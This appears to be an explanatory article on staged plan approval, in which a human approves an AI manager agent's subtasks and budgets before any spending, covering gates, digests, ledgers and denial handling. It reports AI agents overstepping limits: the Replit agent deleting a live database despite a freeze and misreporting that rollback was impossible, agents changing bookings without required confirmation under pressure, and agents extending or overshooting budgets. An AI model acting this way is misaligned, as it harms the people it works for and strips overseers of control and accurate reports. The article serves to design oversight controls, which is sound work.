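# Staged delegation: human approval of an AI manager's plan before any spending

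## What plan approval is and where it is used

Plan approval is a way to keep a human in charge of an AI system that delegates work. A person gives a goal to an AI agent, which is a language model that can act through software, for instance by running code, sending messages or making payments. The agent splits the goal into subtasks, chooses who or what will carry out each one, and puts a price on each. No subtask starts and no money is spent until a human has read the plan and decided whether to approve it.

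The *manager* is the agent that splits the task into subtasks. A *worker* carries out a subtask and can be another AI agent, an ordinary program, or a person. The *staged plan* is the recorded list of subtasks, workers and budgets, and "staged" means the list has no effect yet. The *approver* is the human who may approve the plan, deny it or send it back for changes.

Staged delegation needs software that withholds money and access from the manager until a human approves the plan. Instructions to wait are not enough. Lecture slides from UT Austin describe a July 2025 case in which a coding agent on the platform Replit ran a destructive command on a live database despite repeated instructions to freeze the code. The command deleted records on about 1,200 executives and about 1,200 companies, which were later restored. According to the slides, the freeze was only an instruction, the agent still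 had working credentials, and no human saw the exact command before it ran.

### A customer survey for $1,000

Suppose someone at a company asks an AI manager to find out what its customers think and sets a spending limit of $1,000. The manager proposes four subtasks.

| Subtask | Budget | Needs |
|---|---|---|
| A. Write the questionnaire | $60 | nothing |
| B. Recruit and pay 200 respondents at $3 each | $600 | nothing |
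| C. Analyse the answers | $90 | A and B |
| D. Write the report | $150 | C |

The budgets total $900, which leaves $100 in reserve. If the approver says yes, A and B can start, C can start once both are finished, and D can start after C. If the approver never answers, the company still has its $1,000, less the computing cost of the planning.

The gate comes after planning and before spending, rather than when the manager starts to think about the problem or when the report arrives. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue that delegation involves handing over authority, responsibility and accountability for the outcome, as well as dividing up a task. On that view, the manager can draft and revise the table above without delegating anything. Delegation happens when a worker gets the right to act and spend, so a human's consent matters most at that point.

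Tomašev and colleagues also list properties of a task that should affect how someone delegates it. Two of these, reversibility and verifiability, differ sharply among the subtasks here. Somebody can rewrite a bad questionnaire, but probably can't recover $600 paid to respondents. Verifiability is how hard and costly it is to check the result. The approver can count 200 completed responses, but has no equally easy way to check whether the analysis is any good. Approving the whole plan at once covers all four subtasks despite these differences.

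In the survey, a human delegates to the manager, the manager delegates to its workers, and the worker on B pays members of the public for their time. Tomašev and colleagues treat this last step, from AI to human, as a form of delegation in its own right. It is also the least settled in practice. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of agents that act outside a chat window, found no general protocol for recruiting people across institutions to do arbitrary work, paying them and checking what they did. It describes the risk that an agent can pay a person to do what its own software does not let it do, such as be physically present somewhere or use access that depends on the person's identity. An approver who looks only at the prices could miss this.

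Tomašev and colleagues draw on contingency theory, the view in organisational research that no structure is best everywhere, to suggest that fixed checks suit stable conditions. Under high uncertainty, they would have the human step in when trouble arises instead of at a checkpoint set in advance, which counts against plan approval. A survey is fairly predictable, so this objection is not very strong here, but it would be for an open-ended investigation whose third step depends on what the first one finds. Their framework also provides no finished design to compare with plan approval. *AESP* (2026), which proposes an economic protocol for agents under human control, notes that the framework covers matters from task specification to rollback but leaves implementation open.

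### The manager as a research problem

Google Cloud already uses the word "manager" for the AI at the top of a multi-agent system, which may weigh several ways of dividing the work and keeps dividing it until the pieces are simple enough to monitor and verify. *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams* (Masters, Vellanki and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account, and proposes the "Autonomous Manager Agent" as a challenge for the field. This manager turns a loose goal into a task graph, in which each node is a task and each arrow is a dependency. It then assigns human and AI workers, watches progress, revises the graph when something goes wrong, and keeps the "stakeholder" (the person who set the goal) informed.

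Masters and colleagues model this as a partially observable stochastic game, a mathematical model in which several players act on incomplete information and may want different things. The manager can inspect the state of the work, change the graph by adding, removing or splitting tasks, or assign tasks and send messages to workers. Plan approval fits this model as a restriction on the third kind of move. The manager may inspect the work and change the graph freely, but it cannot assign tasks until the human approves the plan.

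Their own proposal does not include that restriction. They want to move from "human-in-the-loop" work, where a person must intervene in most critical decisions, to "human-on-the-loop" work, where the person keeps control of the objectives and the manager runs the operation from moment to moment. The model allows for either. In its general form, the stakeholder is a player who can take actions, and approval could be one of them. In a simpler version, the stakeholder has preferences that may drift over time but takes no actions, and so cannot approve a plan.

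Masters and colleagues also tested managers built on OpenAI's GPT-5 on 20 simulated workflows. The managers could reach the goal, respect the constraints, or finish quickly, but they did not reliably do all three at once. In 2025, that was a reason to have a human review a manager's plans. GPT-5 is now more than a year old, though, so the result is weak evidence about what current managers would propose.

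### Names for the pattern

Makers of agent software have not agreed on a name. Paperclip, a product for running a "company" of agents, has "plan review", under which nothing is staffed until a human approves a specific revision, while ABI-Core's *Plan Confirmation* documents much the same step under the name in its title. "Propose-then-commit" is a looser description of the two steps, with "commit" in roughly the sense that databases give it, the point at which a change takes effect. The UT Austin slides have a near relative, "digest-bound approval of a prepared intent", which concerns a single prepared action more than a whole plan. (A digest is a short fingerprint computed from the exact content, so that the approval fits that content and no other.)

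"Staged delegation" has a less settled meaning. The finance platform Meow uses it for gradually widening an agent's authority. The agent at first only recommends, later prepares transactions, and later still makes small ones under human approval. Those stages follow growing trust in the agent, whereas a staged plan is a single proposal that needs a single answer. Neither "staged delegation" nor the motto "consent before consequence" appears to be an established term for plan approval.

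### Consent and veto

The distinction that matters most here is much older than language models. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied the remote control of undersea vehicles and of their manipulators and sensors. Their report gave the study of automation a ten-level scale of how a human and a computer can share a decision. In paraphrase:

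1. The human does the whole job, up to handing it to the computer to carry out.
2. The computer helps by setting out the options.
3. The computer sets out the options and suggests one, which the human need not follow.
4. The computer selects an action, and the human may or may not do it.
5. The computer selects an action and carries it out if the human approves.
6. The computer selects an action and tells the human in time to stop it.
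7. The computer does the whole job and then tells the human what it did.
8. The computer does the whole job and tells the human only if asked.
9. The computer does the whole job and decides whether the human should hear about it.
10. The computer decides whether to do the job at all, and whether to tell anyone.

Plan approval is level 5, where the workers wait until a person approves the plan. At level 6, they start unless a person vetoes the plan within a set time. A product that approves a plan automatically when a timer runs out is therefore at level 6, whatever its makers call the feature. The two levels can look almost identical on a screen, with the same table of subtasks and the same two buttons, and they differ only when nobody presses either button. If the manager sends the survey plan at five in the afternoon, after the approver has gone home, a company using level 5 loses an evening.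 At level 6, with a one-hour window, the workers start at six, and the first payments to respondents may go out before anyone has read the plan. A veto window might still be the better choice where delay is expensive and mistakes are easy to undo.

The scale describes one decision at a time, which limits its use here. In 2000 Sheridan, Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens divided automation into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree, which suits a staged plan better. The choice of plan stays at level 5, while execution may run at something like level 7, with workers that act first and report later.

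Two of the alternatives to plan approval also fit on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. *Action approval* asks for a human decision before each action, so it repeats level 5 every time. For subtask B that could mean 200 requests to approve $3 each. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* warns that confirming every action can remove the value of delegating. *Standing limits* are rules that a human sets in advance, for example no payment above $5 and no more than $1,000 in total. The agent acts within them without asking, and a human monitors the results, so this is around level 7. Review by another AI has no proper place on the scale, because Sheridan and Verplank considered one human and one computer. A second AI can withhold its consent as a person can, but the human is still not asked before the work goes ahead.

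### How often current models delegate

Plan approval would matter little if AI systems rarely split up work. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) has some of the best recent data on how often they do. It tested models on 160 bookkeeping tasks set in ten invented companies, using two harnesses (the software around a model that feeds it information and runs its tool calls). Eight models ran in a harness built with the company Ramp to mirror its internal set-up. This harness let a model launch subagents, each of which works on a narrower job in its own loop and returns the result.

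| Model | Runs with subagents | Subagents per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 89% | 4.9 |
| GLM-5.2, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.5 | 69–89% | 2.3–3.2 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code, Muse Spark 1.1 | 37–40% | 1.1–1.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5-397B | 12–13% | 0.2–0.4 |

Half of the models delegated in more than two thirds of their runs. Claude Fable 5, which had the highest score on the benchmark, created about five subagents per task. GPT-5.6 Sol did not run in this harness.

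Delegating did not clearly raise scores. Claude Fable 5 scored 0.8 points lower in the harness with subagents than in the plain one, and GLM-5.2, another heavy delegator, scored 0.5 points higher. Only Grok 4.5, which delegated in 69% of its runs, made a gain that remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons (7.5 points). Benchek and colleagues conclude that delegating is more a trait of the model than a cause of better work. An approver should therefore be wary of taking a long list of subtasks as a sign of care.

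These figures measure how often models split up work, not how often they delegated authority to spend. The subagents had read-only tools, so only the main agent could change the books. Benchek and colleagues excluded every task that required a human in the loop, so the benchmark cannot show whether the models would have consulted a human when they should.

Their analysis of failures counts slightly against plan approval. They sampled 74 failures from low-scoring runs of the three best models, and 53 were errors of reasoning while only two were failures of planning. The sample is small, and a language model sorted the failures into categories. In one failure, Claude Fable 5 took a program director's report for a donor's written authorization and released a restricted balance of $15,000. A plan with the line "check restrictions, then release funds" would have looked sensible, and a human who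 saw only that plan would have had little chance of catching an error made while carrying it out.

Instructions for delegating are also appearing in coding agents. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) reproduces a set that tells the agent to make subtasks concrete and self-contained, to give each code-editing subtask its own files, and to plan before it delegates. The planning is meant to save time by keeping the agent from handing off the piece it needs next and then sitting idle.

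### Which products ask first

Products that offer plan approval often make it a setting. ABI-Core's documentation starts with an agent that plans and then runs without pausing, and describes this as fine for writing a haiku but not for deleting files or spending a lot on a large model. A developer can add a checkpoint where the user approves the plan, rejects it or asks for changes. The feature is still in alpha. Flow AI, a framework for building agents, has one approval setting for plans and another for tools. Its sample configuration turns both off for an agent that executes plans, but requires approval every time for one database query.

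Human approval is apparently more central to Blitzy, a product that writes software for large companies. According to Sacra's *Blitzy Plan-Stage Human Approval*, the human's main job is to approve the work order and later check the finished code. This page is investor research, which is weaker evidence than a manual would be. Sacra expects plan approval to become a standard control for corporate buyers, but that forecast is more about sales than safety.

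Other coding tools ask for human approval at a different point. GitLab's *Agent tool governance* describes action approval. By default, an agent can read freely but must wait for a human to click "Approve" or "Reject" each time it calls a tool that writes or deletes. Delegate's *Agentic team management system* describes a manager much like the one in the survey example, which breaks down a request and assigns the pieces to AI engineers, while another agent reviews the code. The human approves the merge into the main codebase at the end, and can make even that step automatic. Approval at the end makes some sense for code, since a team can discard a bad change before it merges. In the customer survey, the $600 for respondents would be spent before the human had anything to approve.

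## How a plan is held, approved and funded

Software that enforces plan approval has to track which plan the human approved and how much money is still available to spend. The manager generates the survey plan as text and can generate a different version a moment later, so approving that text alone would mean little. The manager therefore writes the plan to a record outside itself, which a separate program, the *gate*, then controls. The gate is ordinary code with no language model in it. The manager can send it requests but cannot alter what it holds.

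The whole process runs as follows:

1. The manager writes the plan to a record.
2. The gate freezes the record and computes its digest.
3. The approver reads that same record and decides.
4. The gate stores the decision where the manager cannot write.
5. The gate checks that the digest still matches, that the decision has not expired and that nobody has used it before.
6. The gate reserves the budgets.
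7. The workers carry out the subtasks.
8. The gate returns unspent money.

### Tying the decision to the plan

If someone changes A's budget from $60 to $61, the record's digest changes, so the gate can detect any edit by comparing two short strings. This helps only if the approver reads the frozen record itself. If the manager could write its own summary for the approver's screen, the screen might show 200 respondents while the record listed a different recipient. *AESP* addresses the same danger for single payments with a signing program that reads the amount and recipient from the transaction and ignores any figures the agent declares.

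UT Austin's *Authorization you build* gives a model record for a single action, publishing a make-up quiz. The record lists the student, the opening and closing times, a digest of the questions, and the condition that nobody has attempted the quiz yet. A similar record for subtask B would list the survey panel, the 200 respondents and the $3 each, but it could not include a digest of the questionnaire, because subtask A has not produced it yet. Under the lecture's rule, an approval binds "one exact effect to one exact state, never a goal". No staged plan can fully meet that standard. Approving the survey plan settles who does what and for how much, but leaves the wording of the questions open.

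The stored decision contains the digest, the approver's verified identity, an expiry time and a *nonce*, a random number that the gate accepts only once. The gate blocks a plan that changed after approval because its digest no longer matches. The expiry time prevents an approval given on Monday from starting work on Friday, when the panel may charge more. The nonce prevents the manager from using the same approval twice to draw a second $900. An expiry time alone would not prevent this reuse. Prakash (2026), in *AIP*, describes signed tokens that carry authority from one agent to the next, and acknowledges that someone who captures such a token can replay it until it expires.

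Single-use approval is easy to enforce. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) describes an authorization system in which risky actions need a single-use token tied to the exact action, its parameters and the session. In tests, the system refused replayed, expired and already used tokens. The full set of checks took at most 0.24 milliseconds in 99% of cases on an idle machine, so the delay from requiring approval is mainly the time the human spends reading.

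The sample code from UT Austin lets an approval expire after 15 minutes, which suits a single action. In a plan, D may not start for days, so a limit that short can only cover the time between the human's approval and the reservation of the budgets. The lecture also has the program recheck the facts behind the decision just before it acts, and a gate for plans could do the same as each subtask starts. For B, it might check that the panel still charges $3. If the facts have changed, the old approval does not cover the new ones, and the plan needs an amendment.

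The human's decision must also be protected from tampering by the agent. In *AESP*, a separate process keeps the spending rules, running totals and reservations in storage that the agent's own program cannot write to. This process acts on a human decision only if it is signed with the human's key. A sub-agent's request goes to the human and never to the parent agent, so a manager cannot approve its own worker's spending. All of this depends on the agent having no other route to the signing functions, because an agent that can call them directly can bypass the approval gate.

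After each action, the program writes a receipt that pairs the approval with evidence the program can observe from outside, such as the payment provider's transaction number. UT Austin does not count the agent's own report as evidence. In the Replit case, the agent said a rollback was impossible, but the restore worked.

### Why an instruction in the prompt cannot do this

Telling the manager "Do not spend anything until I approve" is much simpler than building a checkpoint outside the model that every tool call has to pass, but Muruaga argues that the two are not equivalent. A language model reads its instructions together with emails, web pages and messages from impatient people, and any of these can influence what it does next. If it also has working credentials, as the Replit agent did, nothing prevents it from making a payment without approval.

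Sikaroudi (2026), in *Concordat*, measured how often a model breaks a rule in its prompt. Concordat is a Python library that offers a model only the tools allowed at the current stage of a conversation. When a decision belongs to a human, the model can request it but cannot make it. The test used 50 airline customer-service tasks from the benchmark τ-bench, whose policy requires the agent to get an explicit "yes" before it changes a booking. Sikaroudi had the simulated customers push back the first time the agent asked for confirmation.

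With the rule only in the prompt, the standard agent made changes without confirmation in 13 of 50 tasks using gpt-4.1 and in 29 of 128 task-runs using Claude Haiku 5.5. The agent running under Concordat made none. Sikaroudi points out that this zero is partly true by construction, because the gate and the scoring used the same test for confirmation, so the standard agent's failures are more informative. The standard agent running on Haiku never broke the rule when customers were cooperative, so a company that tested its manager only with such customers could easily conclude that a prompt was enough. Checking the final result would not have helped much either. In the first Haiku run under pressure, 8 of the 13 tasks with an unconfirmed change still received full marks because the final booking was correct.

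Neither model is among the strongest now available, and a stronger one might resist pressure for longer. But the approver could not know in advance when it would give in.

Models also seem to be poor judges of their own budgets. Ramp Labs, the research arm of a finance company, made coding agents choose whether to extend their budget or stop when they reached their token limit. The agents chose to extend 97% of the time when that was the default, and 79% of the time when the prompt presented both choices neutrally. The reasons they gave depended more on how the prompt was framed than on the state of the work.

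### Spent, reserved and remaining

Every budget in the plan follows the same rule:

spent + reserved + remaining = total

Before approval, "spent" and "reserved" are both zero, so the whole total is in "remaining". Approval moves money from "remaining" to "reserved", where only one subtask can use it. Payment moves it from "reserved" to "spent". Suppose A ends up costing $52, only 190 people answer the survey, and C and D cost $85 and $140.

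| Moment | Spent | Reserved | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before approval | $0 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Just after approval | $0 | $900 | $100 |
| A finished, 100 respondents paid | $352 | $540 | $108 |
| All subtasks finished | $847 | $0 | $153 |

Each row adds up to $1,000. The same rule applies within each subtask. While B's worker is paying the 101st respondent, B has spent $300 of its $600, has reserved $3 for that payment, and has $297 left. Tokens need a separate ledger because surplus tokens cannot pay a respondent.

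The gate grants a reservation only if the amount fits within what remains, and it has to check and reserve in one indivisible step. Otherwise two workers could each ask for $80 of the $100 reserve at the same moment, both find $100 available, and together commit $160. *AESP* prevents this by processing no other request between the check and the reservation. An open-source budget ledger on pkg.go.dev uses a "compare-and-set", an operation that writes a new balance only if the old one has not changed since it was read.

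Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, set out similar rules for a manager that hands parts of its budget to workers. They suggest keeping back a reserve of 10–15% for coordination and surprises, and the survey's $100 is at the bottom of that range. When a worker finishes, its unspent money goes back to a shared pool:

available = reserve + the sum of (budget − cost) over finished subtasks

After A, this gives $100 + $8 = $108, as in the table. Ye and Tan let other agents draw on the pool, so that cheap subtasks subsidise expensive ones. Plan approval should be stricter. The human approved $150 for D, so although the $8 left over from A is available again, raising D's budget to $158 needs a new decision.

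### An allowance for planning

Planning costs money before the plan is approved. The manager uses tokens to work out the plan, and it may pay for information, such as a search service that looks up what survey panels charge. Blocking all spending until approval would therefore block planning too. To avoid this, the human can grant a small allowance along with the goal, say $10, with its own balance separate from the $1,000. The same rule applies to the allowance. When it runs out, planning stops, and the manager has to submit what it has or ask for more.

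The allowance should be spent only on information. UT Austin sorts actions by their consequences. An agent may read files and inspect logs automatically, but it needs a human to approve the exact action before it sends an email or deploys software, and deleting data requires two people or an emergency procedure. Planning should be treated like reading and inspecting, but with a spending cap. A $10 deposit to hold a panel's quote would fit within the allowance, but it should go in the plan because it commits the company to an outside party.

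In Ye and Tan's Agent Contracts, a contract begins as a draft, and the system reserves resources and starts monitoring only when someone activates it. The manager's own contract, which is already active, can cover the cost of drafting a worker's contract, but the first plan in a chain has no parent contract, so a human has to fund it separately. That funding also has to cover revisions, since the manager spends more on planning each time the approver sends the plan back.

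### Limits that permit overspending

A worker can overspend its budget if the software checks each payment separately against the limit. Suppose B has a limit of $600. Three payments of $600 would all pass, so B could spend $1,800, which is more than the company's entire limit. If the software kept a running balance, it would refuse the second payment because the first would have used up the $600. A worker could overspend this way without bad intent, for example by retrying a payment that it had wrongly recorded as failed.

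The budget fields in AIP are ceilings of this kind. Each time an agent passes authority on, the new token's budget must be no higher than the old one's. But when an agent uses a token, the verifier checks only that the declared budget is not negative. Prakash acknowledges this and leaves it to the software that runs the agents to track total spending. AIP rejected all 600 attacks in his tests, but none of the six kinds of attack, which included widened permissions, expired tokens and forgeries, tried to overspend through many small payments.

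A running balance can fail too, if the software updates it only after the money is spent. *Can Your Agent Outspend Its Limit?* (Bartak, 2026) reports tests that the company Orbyt Labs ran on its own system in September 2026 with a ceiling of one cent. The ceiling stopped the agents only after estimated use had reached about $0.48 in one case and $0.40 in another. Both figures are estimates of usage under a subscription, not invoiced amounts. The company's protocol called this a reservation, which Bartak says is wrong because the records show that the agents stopped after crossing the limit. In the first case, use reached about 48 times the ceiling, but the same excess of 47 cents would be about half of one percent of C's $90.

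This matters more when a single step can spend more. If B's worker pays respondents in batches of $300 and the software checks the balance only between batches, the worker could start a batch with $597 already spent and finish at $897. The amount of each payment is known beforehand, so the gate can easily reserve the money before the worker pays.

Model calls are harder, because nobody knows what a call will cost until it returns. Docker's *Budget* describes limits that its software for running agents checks between turns. A run can therefore overshoot by the turn already in progress, and Docker advises users to leave some headroom. Ye and Tan saw a larger overshoot. In 50 trials with three agents each, the budgets that the manager handed out never added up to more than its own, which they report as zero violations of their conservation law. Yet in one trial an agent with a budget of 40,000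 tokens used 56,000 before the monitor stopped it. This did not violate the law, because the manager had still not handed out more than it had.

The alternative is to reserve the most that a call could cost and refund what it doesn't use. Concordat does part of this by limiting the length of the model's next response to the tokens that remain. The ledger on pkg.go.dev guarantees its ceiling only if the estimate is an upper limit. High estimates tie up money that other subtasks could have used, but this is a minor drawback when the subtask is C and the whole budget is $90.

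### When a payment goes through and its record is lost

Reserving money in advance still leaves one serious gap. Suppose B's worker pays respondents in four batches of $150. The payment provider pays the fourth batch, but the worker's server crashes before it records the result. The ledger shows $450 spent and $150 reserved. After an hour without a recorded result, the software treats the payment as failed and releases the $150. The worker then pays another batch. The ledger then shows $600 spent, but the company has paid $750.

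Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, analyse this kind of failure. In their example, two workers share permission for two payments. One reply gets lost, the system refunds the unit, and three payments go through. Every step follows the rules for dividing a budget, so a system that checks only the division will miss it. Their remedy is to treat a payment as charged for as long as its outcome is uncertain, and they divide the budget more finely:

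available + in transit + reserved + quarantined + committed + forfeited = issued

"In transit" covers money moving from one agent's budget to another's. "Quarantined" money belongs to payments that the system may have sent but cannot yet confirm, and "committed" money is definitely spent. An amount leaves quarantine when the provider confirms the payment, when there is proof that the payment did not and cannot happen, or when the system writes the money off as "forfeited". The system never releases money just because time has passed, so some may stay locked for good even though nobody spent it. Each payment has a fixed key, which lets the checkpoint that sends it recognise a repeated request and avoid paying twice.

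This is compatible with the usual advice to keep reservations short, because a reservation can safely lapse before the gate sends the payment but must not lapse afterwards. runcycles, a specification for budget software, warns of "zombie reservations", which remain after a program reserves money and then crashes, and recommends small reservations that expire after 10 to 30 seconds. Within a plan, short reservations suit the individual payments to respondents, but the $150 for D has to stay reserved until C is finished, however long that takes.

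Zhu and Wang assumed in their proofs that every payment passes through a trusted checkpoint and that records survive a crash. They also searched small models of the system exhaustively and ran crash tests on two processes sharing a database. These tests caught a deliberately broken version that refunded money after a timeout. Zhu and Wang did not test the design in a live deployment.

The problem has a neater solution for data. *FactGate* (Wu, 2026) budgets how much information an agent may extract from a company's database, which could matter for C if the analysis draws on customer records. The system reserves part of the budget, runs the query, records the charge, and only then releases the result. If it crashes before recording the charge, it releases nothing. A payment to a respondent cannot work this way, because the company cannot hold back the money once the provider has sent it. In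 Wu's tests, queries through the system also cost between 22 and 144 times as much as direct ones.

### Dividing one budget among several workers

A manager can give each worker its own share of the budget or let all of them draw on a shared budget. In Docker, agents assigned to the same named budget share a single limit. If each agent got a separate copy of the limit, a run could multiply its budget by creating more agents. But one worker can use up a shared budget. If the survey had a single budget of $900, B could overspend and leave nothing for the report.

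Separate shares avoid that, and they also work when machines lose contact. Zhu and Wang show that two workers who cannot communicate risk overspending if both remain free to spend the same unallocated dollar. B's worker can keep paying from its own $600 while cut off from the rest of the system.

When a parent agent delegates work in Concordat, the library deducts the worker's allowance from the parent's, so the same money can't be spent twice. Version 0.0.3 had a bug that allowed negative amounts. A parent agent with $1,000 that gave a worker −$500 would have ended up with $1,500, and the accounts would still have balanced, since $1,500 − $500 = $1,000. The rule must therefore also forbid negative amounts, a condition Sikaroudi added in version 0.0.4. That release also fixed a bug that let the library keep running after a dollar budget ran out.

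The same money can also be counted twice when a subtask depends on several others. If subtask C needs the results of both A and B, and each passes C a reference to the same $100 reserve, software that adds the two amounts will credit C with $200. Zhu and Wang avoid this by giving every portion of the budget a single owner and a traceable history.

| Work | How workers get their budgets | Evidence | Left to others |
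|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and Tan | Shares that add up to no more than the manager's budget | 50 trials, one large overshoot by a worker | Stopping a model call midway |
| Sikaroudi | A share removed from the parent | 59 software tests; the airline study tested confirmations, not budgets | Charging dollar costs |
| *AESP* | A limit reserved from the parent's budget, with each payment also charged to the parent | 208 software tests, no experimental results yet | Keeping agents away from the signing functions |
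| Prakash | A ceiling no higher than the parent's | 600 attacks rejected, none of them on total spending | Adding up what agents spend |
| Muruaga | Ceilings that can only fall as authority passes down | A proof for one line of delegation, 99 test scenarios | Scoring risks and setting thresholds |
| Wu | One shared ledger of data released | Formal arguments and tests on a single machine | Limiting what agents infer from the data |
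| Zhu and Wang | Exclusive credits moved from parent to worker | Conditional proofs, model checks, crash tests | Routing every payment through the checkpoint |
| Docker | A common pot | Product documentation only | Pricing models that the software does not know |

Most of this evidence shows that the bookkeeping works in tests its own designers wrote. None of it comes from a company that let a manager spend real money under an approved plan. Several of the systems also count the cost of running models more readily than the cost of what the agents buy. Concordat counts tokens and tool calls automatically, but the application has to report dollars. Docker's cost limit covers only model responses with a known price. In the survey, either system could track the tokens for C and D quite well but miss the $600 for respondents, unless a developer connected the payments to the ledger.

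## What happens when the human says no

Denying the survey plan leaves the company's $1,000 untouched. What the manager may do next depends on choices that the software's designer has to make:

- whether a denial covers one subtask or the whole plan
- whether it ends the matter or invites a revision
- whether the manager receives the reason
- whether it also blocks similar proposals later
- how many times the manager may resubmit
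- what the software does if the approver never answers, or closes the window
- where the money goes that the plan would have used

Makers of agent software disagree on most questions about what should happen after a human says no. A "Reject" button can mean "stop for good" in one product and "try something else" in another.

### Denying one subtask

Suppose the approver likes the idea of a survey but won't pay respondents $600, so denies only subtask B. Under an all-or-nothing rule, this denies the whole plan, and the gate releases $0. Under a dependency rule, the gate releases money for every subtask that can still run. C needs the answers from B, and D needs C, so the gate releases A's $60 and withholds $840 ($600 + $90 + $150). A cruder rule would withhold only B's $600. The gate would then reserve $300 for A, C and D, but $240 of that would go unused because C and D could never start.

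The dependency rule can leave the company buying A alone, which may not be worth the money. A questionnaire that nobody answers is worth nothing unless the company has another way to reach its customers, such as its own mailing list. The dependencies in a plan show which work has to come first, but not which work is pointless without what follows. The result is even odder if the approver denies A instead. According to the plan, B needs nothing from the other subtasks, so the gate would release $600 to recruit and pay 200 people with no questionnaire to give them.

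The prices of the subtasks that are still approved may also be wrong. The manager priced C and D for a survey with 200 answers. The approver can say yes or no to each of the four subtasks, which gives 16 combinations. In six of these, including the one that approves nothing, every approved subtask has what it needs. The manager has worked out only one of the six, the full plan.

A partial approval should therefore produce a new plan before any work starts. The gate records which subtasks the approver accepted, releases nothing, and passes the record to the manager. The manager might then propose sending the questionnaire to the company's own mailing list without paying anyone. That plan would cost $300 (A, C and D at their old prices) and need its own digest and approval. If the approver wants only the questionnaire, the new plan has one line and takes seconds to read.

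Google's *Manage approvals* applies much the same principle to documents, requiring every reviewer to approve the same version of a file. If someone edits the file before the last reviewer has answered, the earlier approvals reset. An edit after final approval only triggers a banner stating that the current version differs from the approved one. A banner would be too weak for a staged plan, because workers could already be spending money under the changed text.

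Some software lets the approver fix the problem directly. LangChain, which makes tools for building agents, offers four replies when an agent pauses before a tool call: approve it, edit it, reject it with feedback, or answer in place of the tool. Editing works well for a single call, such as correcting the recipient of an email. In the survey, the approver could cut B to $300, enough for 100 respondents. But half as many answers might be too few for the analysis in C, so the manager should check the other subtasks before the gate freezes the edited plan.

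### Final refusals and requests for changes

After a final refusal the manager should stop, and after a revision request it should keep planning, so the approver needs a separate button for each. Paperclip's *Approvals* describes both. An agent acting as chief executive writes a strategy for reaching the company's goal, usually a few paragraphs and a first set of tasks. The agent cannot move any task to "in progress" until the human user, whom Paperclip calls the board, approves the strategy. If the human rejects it, Paperclip discards it and the agent does not try again unless the human tells it to. If the human requests a revision, the request stays open, and the agent changes the strategy and resubmits it.

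This is close to plan approval, but the strategy has no documented budget for each task. Monthly budgets appear in separate requests to "hire" new agents, so approving the strategy sets the direction of the work but leaves most spending decisions until those requests. The decision-maker may not be human, since Paperclip's *Approval Commands* lets board-authorized automation decide requests.

According to Paperclip's reference for programmers, a request can be pending, approved, rejected or waiting for revision. The diagram in the user guide also includes "resubmitted", but resubmitting makes the request pending again. The agent may resubmit its strategy without changing anything. The human can also approve a strategy after sending it back but before the agent revises it, which would approve the version they had just objected to. If the gate checked the digest, it would at least be clear which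 version the human had approved.

Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building groups of agents under a manager, includes plan review. The user can approve the plan or ask for a revision, but cannot reject it. Someone who decides that the goal was a bad idea has to stop the program some other way. After too many rounds without progress, the manager makes a new plan, which the user reviews along with a record of progress so far. Plan review is off by default in Python but on by default in .NET, Microsoft's programming platform.

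In ABI-Core, a "no" cancels the plan and nothing runs. If the user asks for changes, the agent asks what to change and then plans again from the original request and the feedback. The sample code does not put the old plan in the new prompt, so an approver who asked only for a cheaper survey panel could get back a plan in which the analysis had changed too, and would have to read the whole plan again. Showing the differences between the two versions would help, and the software could do that without a language model.

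A rejection has a milder effect in the OpenAI Agents SDK, a kit for building agents that supports action approval. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* explains that the rejected tool call does not run, but the agent continues. The software sends the model a rejection message, and the model can then try something else. The human can also decide some calls and leave others pending without holding up the decided ones. This works well for separate actions, but when subtasks depend on each other, it brings back the problem of buying A without B.

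### Reasons, and what else a denial blocks

A manager that receives only "no" has to guess what was wrong. The approver may have objected to B because of the price, because of the survey panel, or because they don't want to pay customers for opinions at all. Each objection calls for a different revision. Paperclip lets the human attach a note to any decision, and OpenAI lets the developer choose the text the model receives after a rejection. In ABI-Core, a plain "no" doesn't include a reason.

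Reasons can also backfire. If the approver writes "no single subtask over $500", the manager may split B into two subtasks of $300 each. This need not be deception, since splitting B is the most literal way to meet the objection. A limit on the total, such as "no more than $300 to respondents altogether", is harder to get around.

A digest of the denied plan can't block similar proposals, because a plan with $599 for B instead of $600 has a different digest. To block them, the gate needs a condition it can check, such as "no payments to this panel before December". The approver then has to write a short standing rule as well as press a button.

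OpenAI has a simple version of such a rule. A human can reject a tool for the rest of the run, and the decision still applies if someone saves the run and resumes it later. For B, this rule would be too broad if the agent pays respondents with a general payment tool, because it would block all the agent's other payments as well. It would also be too narrow, because the agent could still buy gift cards for respondents with a different tool.

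### How often the manager may resubmit

Paperclip sets no limit on the number of revisions, so that the human can keep asking for changes until the strategy is right. This works well for improving a decent plan, but is riskier when the plan is bad and the manager keeps submitting much the same thing.

Suppose a bad plan has a 10% chance of getting past the approver each time it is submitted. Over five submissions, the chance that it gets through is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. This assumes the five readings are independent, which is not quite realistic. The approver will probably do better if they remember why they refused the first version, and may do worse if they are tired of the subject.

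A limit of, say, three submissions would reduce the figure to 27%. If the third were rejected, the goal would go back to the human, who could restate it, give it to another manager or drop it. The planning allowance sets a second limit. But either limit can cut off a plan that needed only one more change.

### When nobody answers

If the human doesn't respond, no work should start and no money should be spent, just as after a denial. But the manager can't tell from silence what the human thinks of the plan. The Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data, makes this distinction when a server asks the user for information. The user can accept or decline, and a third outcome, "cancel", applies if the user closes the dialog, presses Escape, or has a browser that fails to load. The standard suggests offering alternatives after a decline and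 asking again later after a cancel. The Agent Client Protocol has the same three outcomes.

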